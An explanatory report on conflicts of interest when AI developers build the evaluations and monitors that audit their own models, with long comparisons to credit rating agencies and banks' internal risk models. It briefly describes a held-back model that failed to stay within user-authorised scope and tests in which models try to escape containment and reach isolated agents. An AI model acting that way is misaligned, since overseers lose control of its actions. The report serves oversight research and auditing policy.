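# Conflicts of interest when AI developers build the tools that audit their own systems

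## What an auditing conflict is, and who makes the tools that check AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence also build many of the tools that test it, and they act on the results themselves. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, staff test each new model and compare the results with danger levels set by the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. They hold a safety review before the model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before it is released to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them.

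In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised. Nearly two months later it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI wrote that definition, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards allowed a release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, and that its rival Anthropic was days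 away from a stock-market debut.

None of this shows that the tests were wrong, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the September decision. But outsiders who want to know whether the November decision was equally sound depend heavily on OpenAI's own account.

### Conflict and independence

Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge impartially but stand to gain or lose depending on what they conclude. The conflict does not by itself show that the judgement is wrong. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict even if every call is correct.

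*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes financial conflicts, which disclosure and recusal can manage, from political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to detect. A developer that tests its own model has a financial conflict, but disclosure and recusal do little to address it. Disclosure adds little because people already know who owns the model, and recusal would require someone else to do the testing.

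Auditors classify audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, so a first-party evaluation of an AI system is a test run by the company that developed it. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with a stake in the result examines a supplier, as when a bank tests a model it is about to license. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. An evaluation can be just a measurement, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

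Writers on AI disagree about how separate from the developer an auditor must be to count as independent. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, count auditors a company employs as independent if they work apart from its product and engineering teams. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require evaluators to be able to form and publish judgements without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access, to repeat their tests, and to keep the work going over time. A safety team inside OpenAI could meet the first definition but would probably fail the second.

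Financial auditing distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no interest sways its judgement, and independent in appearance if it has no tie that would make a reasonable outsider doubt its independence. Nobody can inspect a motive, so rules tend to focus on appearance. Under the American rules that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes, an audit firm must disclose in writing, before it takes on a client and every year afterwards, all relationships that people might reasonably think bear on its independence. An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. A company's own testers may be scrupulous and still lack independence in appearance, while an outside firm with no visible ties may soften its findings to keep a client. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to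 its records and staff, are even harder to classify.

### Who builds the tools

This report covers three kinds of tool. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A monitor is a system that watches a model's actions or written reasoning, during training or use, and flags suspect behaviour. A progress measure is an index or series of tests that people use to judge and forecast how fast AI capability, or research done by AI, is advancing.

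Developers are well placed to build monitors, because monitors have to run inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI reports that it monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Both developers and outsiders measure AI progress. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish measurements of how much of their own research AI carries out, and research organisations such as METR and Epoch AI maintain their own data series. Developers, universities, start-ups, government institutes and others all build evaluations. The share of these tools that developers build is harder to establish, and the two most relevant studies each count something slightly different.

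Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 people who do such work. They counted checklists and statements of principle as tools, as well as software. They put 184 tools under setting and managing standards and 116 under analysing a system's performance (a table in the same paper has 194 and 126). Two helped auditors communicate their results. Who had built a tool varied with its purpose. For-profit companies had made nine of the 12 tools (75.0%) classed as "transparency infrastructure", the interfaces and databases through which a system's operator gives outsiders controlled access to it, but only eight of the 42 (19.0%) that auditors use to gather data independently, such as programs that scrape websites. Large technology companies had also built most of the dominant toolkits for performance analysis, a category that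 includes IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's Language Interpretability Tool.

In this sample, outsiders therefore tended to own the tools for examining systems from outside, while companies tended to own the tools for gaining inside access. One auditor said that those who get access are usually willing to say nice things about the technology. The figures do not measure self-testing, because "for-profit" covers start-ups that sell audits as well as the firms that undergo them. The tools are mostly Western and in English, and the collection stops in 2023, several generations of models ago.

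Adan and colleagues studied the resources an evaluation depends on: computing power, access to the models, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. They coded 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, plus 29 records of the roles ten government AI institutes played in three international joint tests. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the resources. Evaluators who designed their own tests but ran them on other people's resources were at most partially independent. For example, an African research community designed Uhura, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Only two of the 12 projects rated "high", and both controlled their design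 and their resources.

Adan and colleagues concede that the result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The dependence is also not always on a company. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise, including Singapore's and Britain's, also ran the models. The coding records who depended on whom. Such dependence creates an opportunity for influence but doesn't prove that anyone used it.

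### Where a developer's interest can enter

A developer can influence a tool at seven points, and care at one of them does not protect the rest.

- What the tool tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, quote a developer's representative who said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".
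- How hard it tests. A tester who gives a model few attempts, poor software or little computing time will find less danger than is there.
- Where the pass mark lies. OpenAI's "Critical" level is OpenAI's own.
- Who judges. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.
- Who sees the result. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information.
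- Who pays, for which the standard example is the credit rating agency, paid by the firm it rates.
- Who owns the tool, and so can alter it, reprice it or withdraw it. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter had begun to charge heavily for data interfaces on which audits relied.

In this report, a tool can "inherit" its maker's incentives in three ways. First, its results may err in the developer's favour, as when a company's test rates its model safe but an outsider who repeats the test with the same access finds that it is not. Second, some topics may go unmeasured, as when a developer tests its model for hate speech but never examines the working conditions of the people who moderate its data. Third, findings may stay unpublished. One of the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had seen an audited organisation block the publication of results.

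Each meaning requires different proof. Showing an error in the developer's favour requires repeating the test or already knowing the right answer. Comparing the developer's tests with an independent list of subjects reveals missing topics. Suppressed findings are the hardest to prove because the party that suppressed them holds the evidence, and obtaining it usually requires a witness or a right of access.

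Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 sources published after release, on seven social topics including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ran from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed account. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8.06% of the developers' reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation, and reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023.

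The gap is real, but the comparison favors outside researchers. The team searched for outside papers on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, which tend to be detailed, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it omitted. The scores also measure only how detailed the reporting is, so they don't show whether it is sound or whether developers' results are biased. A zero may mean that the developer never ran a test, or that it ran one and didn't report it. The ten interviews point to both, and to a more innocent third cause, which is that some topics lack a reliable test method. That explanation fits privacy better than emissions, which developers used to report. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad.

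### The case for tools that developers build

Developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot find out without help. Reuel and colleagues, despite their criticism, conclude that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, what a model cost and what infrastructure it ran on. Developers also have more practice at evaluating their systems. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's telecommunications agency, published its conclusions on AI accountability after asking for public comments. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) describes internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones.

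Speed also matters because models change so often that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can test during training, when there is still time to act on the results. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the study by Adan and colleagues documents access to a model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

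Security is another reason for developers to test their own systems. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment, reach the live internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Outsiders would need access to the models and detailed knowledge of the defences to run that test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, told NTIA that internal evaluation is necessary where a company cannot easily or securely give others enough access. It added that in such cases the company should state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests for them, and what it would do if it found them.

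Developers also suffer from their own mistakes. After a security incident in July 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI restructured its research systems, and it later paused the training of its most capable models. A company that underestimates a model's dangers may be the first to be harmed, which gives it a strong reason to want accurate tests. That reason is weaker when the harm falls only on users or the public. There is also an argument from fairness. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) held that those who create a risk should have to produce the basic risk model, which outsiders would then check and challenge with their own information.

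NTIA accepted much of this. It called both kinds of evaluation important and expected that independent evaluators would often start from a company's self-assessment, but it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough. Companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders would be, and one commenter, the engineering body IEEE, called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". Companies also often keep their internal evaluations private. The public will not keep trusting results without independence, which is a foundation of auditing in other fields and has proven necessary there as a check on management's own view.

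NTIA was concerned that companies might examine themselves less rigorously if the law forced them to publish their self-examinations, a worry that the software trade group BSA had raised. Secrecy can make a test more candid but less useful to everyone else. NTIA saw this as a reason to add outside evaluators rather than simply open the internal files.

Almost everyone in this debate has a stake in it. The comments NTIA cites for the maturity of internal testing come largely from industry associations, and the one it cites for the importance of independence comes from Trail of Bits, which sells security audits. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) grants that developers' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and transparent, objects that evaluator and evaluated are the same entity, and proposes its own method as the remedy. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for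 organisations that evaluate models. NTIA wrote only that self-evaluators "may be more forgiving", and did not measure the difference. Its strongest evidence is the experience of other industries. Finance has tried both of the arrangements now common in AI, in which a firm either pays an outsider for a verdict or measures its own risk.

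## Credit rating agencies: raters paid by the firms they rate

Since the 1970s, companies that borrow by selling bonds have paid outside agencies to grade those bonds. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a letter grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to repay, down to D, for default. Moody's, the third large agency, uses slightly different letters. Bonds graded BBB- or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

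*Credit Rating Agencies* (Bradshaw, 2021) explains that most investors have neither the time nor the resources to analyse a borrower themselves. A letter grade spares them the work. John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. No law referred to his grades, and they mostly reflected public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield (the return investors demand for holding it) rose.

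Regulators later gave ratings legal force. Around 1930 some Federal Reserve banks began to judge their portfolios by ratings, and the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, started treating bonds rated BBB or better more favourably. From the mid-1970s, American statutes and rules increasingly referred to ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designates as "Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations". Ratings came to determine how much capital banks and insurers had to hold against a bond, and some funds could buy only investment-grade debt. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls such a rating a "regulatory license". He argues that issuers buy it mainly for access to the market and would buy it even if it carried no information.

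### How the payer changed

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the firms that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats one explanation for the change, that cheap photocopying spread at about the same time. Subscribers could copy the ratings for people who hadn't paid, and the agencies struggled to stop them. Charging issuers avoids this problem because an issuer wants everyone to see its rating.

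The issuer also wants a high rating, since a better grade makes borrowing cheaper. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in up to $212,500. The agency's reputation gives it a reason to rate accurately, because few people would pay for AAA grades if AAA bonds kept defaulting. A former Moody's executive called the firm's track record its "bread and butter". Whether concern for reputation outweighs the fee is an empirical question.

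### Catering and shopping

When issuers choose their raters, published ratings can end up too high in two ways. An agency can inflate a rating to win or keep a client. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) call this catering in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*. An issuer can also ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favourable, which is called rating shopping. Shopping biases published ratings even if every agency is honest, and the economists Skreta and Veldkamp built on this point in their theory of why ratings were biased before the 2008 financial crisis.

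A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agency is then right on average. An issuer that asks one agency and publishes the answer has an average error of 0. An issuer that asks two and publishes the higher answer has an average error of about 0.56. To see why, call the two errors X and Y. The larger of them equals their average plus half the gap between them:

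max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The average of X and Y is 0 over many bonds. The difference X − Y is normal with standard deviation √2, so |X − Y| averages √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π, or about 1.13. The higher of X and Y exceeds their average by half this gap, so it averages about 0.56. With three agencies, the highest value averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. If one standard deviation equals one notch, say from A to A+, then a bond that its issuer has shopped to three honest agencies will have a grade almost a full notch too high on average.

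The bias depends on how much the raters disagree. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, choosing the highest of three ratings adds only 0.085 on average. Shared errors also shrink the bias. With a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between two agencies' errors, choosing the higher rating adds about 0.18. Skreta and Veldkamp use the role of disagreement to explain why issuers had been paying for decades before an upward bias became apparent. They argue that assets became more complex, and honest raters can differ widely over a complex asset, which lets issuers gain by shopping for the highest rating.

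Catering and shopping need different remedies. A rule that forces issuers to disclose every rating they sought could make shopping harmless, because an investor who knows that the issuer asked three agencies can subtract 0.85. The rule would not address catering, because nobody outside the agency knows what grade it would have given without the pressure. Before the reforms of 2010, an underwriter (the investment bank that arranges a sale) could pay a small contract-breaking fee to keep an unwelcome rating unpublished.

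Shopping also requires that the issuer be able to prevent a rating. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds usually can't, because Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because the companies publish their accounts. Complex packages of loans have no such public record, so their arrangers can avoid a rating by withholding the data.

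### What happened when S&P changed its payer

S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's, and the gap gave researchers a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in bond quality can't explain this, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

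The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut an issuer's yield by roughly 10 basis points, saving $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

This is good evidence that the payer affected the ratings, but it doesn't establish that the new ratings were worse. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the same period and argued that the contracts usefully tied agencies and issuers together. Bonsall found that after the change, the agencies that charged issuers predicted default more accurately and promptly than before, relative to those that charged investors. This may be because they had access to firms' private information,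 which agencies take into account only if the firm pays them. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others. It explains a general rise only if S&P had previously been marking firms down because it lacked information about them.

If an agency rates its long-standing clients more highly because it knows them better, those clients should default less often than other firms that look similar on paper. The evidence in Mählmann (2011), *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, looks more like bias than better knowledge of the clients. Firms with longer relationships got better ratings but didn't have lower default rates, and the ratings benefit was larger for firms with more reason to game the information they supplied or to put pressure on the agency.

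### What happened when a third agency arrived

Legislators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, a minor agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and mergers enlarged it. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings in industries where Fitch was strong with those in industries where it was weak.

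Where Fitch gained share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the yields investors demanded. They also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones. In one version of the test, using S&P's ratings, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

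Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios hadn't become worse predictors of default in the industries where Fitch grew, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch simply did well where defaults were hard to predict. They also guarded against reverse causation by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone. Shopping can't explain the results either, since S&P and Moody's rated nearly all the bonds. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a good reputation is costly to maintain and pays off in future business, so an agency that expects to lose business to a rival has less reason to maintain one. They acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. Another team found that the arrival of a second rater in the insurance market made ratings more informative.

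### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

The most serious failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even when the underlying loans are risky. Arrangers want this tranche to be as large as possible because AAA debt pays the lowest interest. A rating agency uses a model to work out how much of the pool qualifies for AAA.

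Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data from one of the three major agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the results of the agency's model with the ratings it gave. The 2009 version of the paper reports that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment increased the AAA share by 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the fifth of CDOs with the smallest modelled AAA share, where the modelled share was 42.6% and the agency gave 69.4%. They were essentially zero for the fifth with the largest modelled share.

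An agency may have good reasons to adjust its model's result, such as a skilled manager or extra insurance. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons and found that they explained little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, the opposite of what sound judgement would produce. They also found that 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default rate standard for AA. Accounting for both problems, they calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

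These results erred in the paying party's favour when measured against the rater's own rules, but they don't show why. To investigate why, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared Moody's and S&P on 716 CDOs that both had rated. The agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30.3% on average, but they nearly always agreed on the final grade. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upward by 3.5%.

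CDOs with two AAA ratings performed worse than those with one. Issuers shopping among honest agencies would not produce this pattern, because if the agencies had kept to their standards, CDOs that passed two tests should have been safer. Both agencies also later downgraded the CDOs whose ratings they had adjusted upward, which suggests that their original models were more accurate. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies catered to issuers, but add that agencies feel this pressure only because issuers can shop for ratings.

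Former employees described the pressure. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO rating team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he once refused a questionable deal and the banker got his AAA ratings elsewhere. But the SEC went through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, and S&P's president said this cleared the firm. In 2015, S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a Justice Department suit alleging that it had inflated ratings out of concern for market share and profit.

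Ties other than rating fees can also compromise a judgement. Arthur Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts, and large shareholders of Moody's also owned stakes in firms it rated. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied two of these shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds issued by the two shareholders' important holdings more favourably than S&P did, and the difference grew with the size and length of the holding.

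### Bad models and bad laws

Some of the failure may have been incompetence. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), 64% of all downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008 involved securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. Agencies rated such products with error-prone simulations, and a wrong assumption about house prices would have made thousands of ratings wrong at once, even if no one wanted to please a client.

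Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, tests whether fees from issuers explain S&P's inaccurate ratings. Almost nobody issued subprime mortgage bonds (bonds backed by loans to risky borrowers) after mid-2007, so S&P could have corrected its old ratings without losing new business. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of market indices would lose some of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill.

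The test is weaker than Lucas suggests. S&P still had other business with banks and issuers, and every downgrade meant admitting that an earlier rating had been wrong. S&P's errors are measured against UBS's predictions, which come partly from Lucas's own research at the time. His argument also doesn't show that the issuer-pays model is harmless. He thinks that S&P made money for decades without needing to be good at credit analysis, and so stopped being good at it. If he's right, a conflict of interest can erode a rater's competence, and removing the conflict won't restore it. Nor can poor models explain why the agencies overrode their models in the issuer's favour.

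Legal reliance on ratings gives investors a reason to want inflated ratings too. A bank or insurer that must hold less capital against a highly rated bond may prefer a generous grade to an accurate one. Charging investors instead of issuers therefore removes the issuers' influence but leaves the investors' influence in place. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which let investors collect the extra return while avoiding the capital requirements.

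Other comparisons of the two payment models conflict. Griffin and colleagues cite one study in which Egan-Jones's ratings were superior and another in which issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and less timely, while Bonsall's results from the 1970s favour issuer-pays. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays as the stronger and less biased signal, noting that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, higher ratings went with fewer defaults over ten years. But ratings could meet that standard even if AAA bonds defaulted far more often than AAA is supposed to allow, as long as they defaulted less often than BBB bonds.

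### What the reforms changed

In 2006, Congress gave the SEC power to register and oversee rating agencies. The law was also meant to increase their number, though Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that more agencies were unlikely to help. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to inspect the agencies every year, and removed some of their protection from lawsuits. It also called for issuers to disclose the ratings they had solicited.

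Partnoy judged in 2017 that these reforms had failed. Many rules still referred to ratings, and institutions still relied on them mechanically. Inspectors found numerous failures but didn't name the agencies responsible, so no agency's reputation suffered, and the SEC itself undid the new liability. Bradshaw thought in January 2020 that the inspections were still ineffective. Lucas, writing in 2023, agreed that the new rules had not made ratings more accurate and said that one of them had made ratings shopping worse, but he reported more progress in reducing regulators' reliance on ratings. By then regulators no longer used ratings to set capital requirements for banks, or for insurers' holdings of mortgage-backed securities.

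Despite all this, issuers still chose and paid their raters in 2023, and critics were still proposing that someone else assign the raters.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator is in much the same position as a bond issuer that hires a rating agency. It can choose the evaluator, pay it, and hire a different one next time. An evaluator that depends on such contracts has a reason to favor the developer in its findings. Access to an unreleased model can create the same incentive, since it may be worth more to an evaluator than a fee. The history of credit ratings makes this a serious concern, though it isn't evidence that any particular AI evaluator has favored a developer.

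AI developers can also shop for favorable results, but when a test measures danger, the favorable score is the lowest one. A developer that commissions three honest tests of whether its model could help build a weapon, and publishes only the lowest score, will understate the danger by about 0.85 standard deviations on the assumptions above. It could also shop without three evaluators, by running one test with three different sets of software and reporting the most reassuring result. Tests that are new and depend heavily on how the tester sets them up give developers many opportunities to do this.

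An unreleased model resembles a collateralized debt obligation more than a corporate bond, because outsiders can't examine it unless the developer lets them. After release, anyone with access can test it without the developer's approval, much as Moody's and S&P rate bonds that nobody has paid them to rate. Unsolicited testing is therefore a check on developers shopping for favorable evaluators, but it comes after the decision to release.

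The legal part of the analogy depends on whether governments grant developers legal permission or protection for favourable reports. If they do, developers gain more from a lenient evaluator. This is why critics apply the lesson of credit ratings to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to check developers.

The largest difference is how errors come to light. Almost all the evidence against the agencies relies on defaults, downgrades, market prices or a second rating of the same bond. Even with these, feedback was slow, since many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature. Feedback on everyday AI failures can be much faster. If an evaluator certifies that a model refuses dangerous requests when it doesn't, users may find out within hours.

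Track records are less useful for judging estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a careful evaluator puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1%, and a lenient one puts it at 0.1%. If two raters disagreed this much about the default rate of 1,000 bonds, the results would soon show who was right, because one rater would expect ten defaults and the other would expect one. But with ten AI models, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 90% if the careful evaluator is right and 99% if the lenient one is, so ten releases without a catastrophe would barely help an outsider decide which evaluator to trust.

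## Banks' internal risk models: firms that build their own measuring tool

Large banks measure the risk of their own loans, whereas a bond issuer pays another company for its rating. Under Basel II, international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank's own risk estimates help determine how much capital it must hold. Capital is money from shareholders, including profits the bank has kept, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that banks want to hold as little capital as they can, because this frees resources for profitable investment. A bank therefore designs and runs its own safety test, and a reassuring result saves it money. An AI developer that tests its own models is in a similar position.

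### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into broad groups with fixed "risk weights". Corporate loans were weighted at 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of their weighted assets, so a €100 million corporate loan required €8 million of capital however risky the borrower was. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer them.

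Basel II kept fixed weights as the standard approach but added an alternative, the internal ratings-based approach, in which a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the simpler version, the regulator supplies the other main inputs, such as the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those too. The Committee's formula then converts the estimates into a risk weight.

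Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company and would lose 45% of the loan if the company defaulted. The bank reports a default probability of 0.5%, but the true figure is 1%. The expected loss is the default probability times the share lost times the size of the loan. The risk weights below come from the Committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which assumes a maturity of 2.5 years.

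| | Reported: 0.5% | True: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | €225,000 | €450,000 |
| Risk weight | 69.61% | 92.32% |
| Capital required (8% of the weighted loan) | €5.57 million | €7.39 million |

The formula confirms these weights. It first asks how likely the borrower would be to default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For a borrower with a 0.5% chance of default in normal conditions, the answer is about 9.8%, and for one with a 1% chance it is about 14.0%. The formula then subtracts the normal probability, because banks should cover expected losses from income and provisions, and multiplies the result by the share lost and by an adjustment for maturity:

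0.45 × (0.098 − 0.005) × 1.33 ≈ 5.6% of the loan

0.45 × (0.140 − 0.010) × 1.26 ≈ 7.4% of the loan

By reporting half the true probability, the bank holds €1.82 million too little capital, about a quarter less than it should. The capital that should support €100 million of these loans now supports €133 million. The saving is proportionally larger for safer borrowers. Halving an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the requirement by about a third, while halving one from 20% to 10% cuts it by about a fifth.

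### German banks, before and after approval

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose internal models. Supervisors had to approve the models for each loan portfolio, and the changeover could take five years. In the meantime, these banks had some loans under internal models and others under the standard approach. The banks estimated default probabilities for both, but an estimate affected the capital requirement only if the loan was already under an internal model.

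From 2008 to 2012, the default rates that banks estimated for loans under internal models averaged 1.8%, but 2.6% of those loans defaulted within a year. For loans still under the standard approach, the estimates averaged 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. The banks slightly overestimated defaults when their estimates didn't affect their costs, but underestimated them when higher estimates would have cost them money. The recession can't explain this, because the gap persisted through the recovery.

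The two sets of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one loan was under an internal model and the other wasn't. For the same company, default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital than when they didn't. The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same borrower. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

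This is direct evidence that the banks' results erred in their own favour, but it doesn't settle whether the banks knew. Their interest rates suggest that they did. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under internal models and 7.9% on other loans, and the difference remained for loans to the same company in the same year. But Behn and colleagues inferred these rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample, and interest rates can reflect more than the risk of default.

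Banks could also underestimate risk without intending to. If several banks make honest but imprecise estimates, the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates attached to new loans will be too low on average. The same selection effect inflates grades when issuers shop for ratings. This explanation fits the findings that banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio changed over, and that the errors were worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates count against it, but they can't rule it out, and they don't accuse the banks of outright fraud.

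### Different banks' estimates for one borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's default probability separately. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the estimates that 15 banks gave for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter, and another's were 69% above it.

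Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Each one-percentage-point drop in a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was associated with a risk estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

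The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link merely reflects banks that like risk, and so hold little capital and sincerely take a relaxed view of borrowers. The link was also stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. Low-capital banks' estimates also did a worse job of explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the banks left out information they had used to set those rates.

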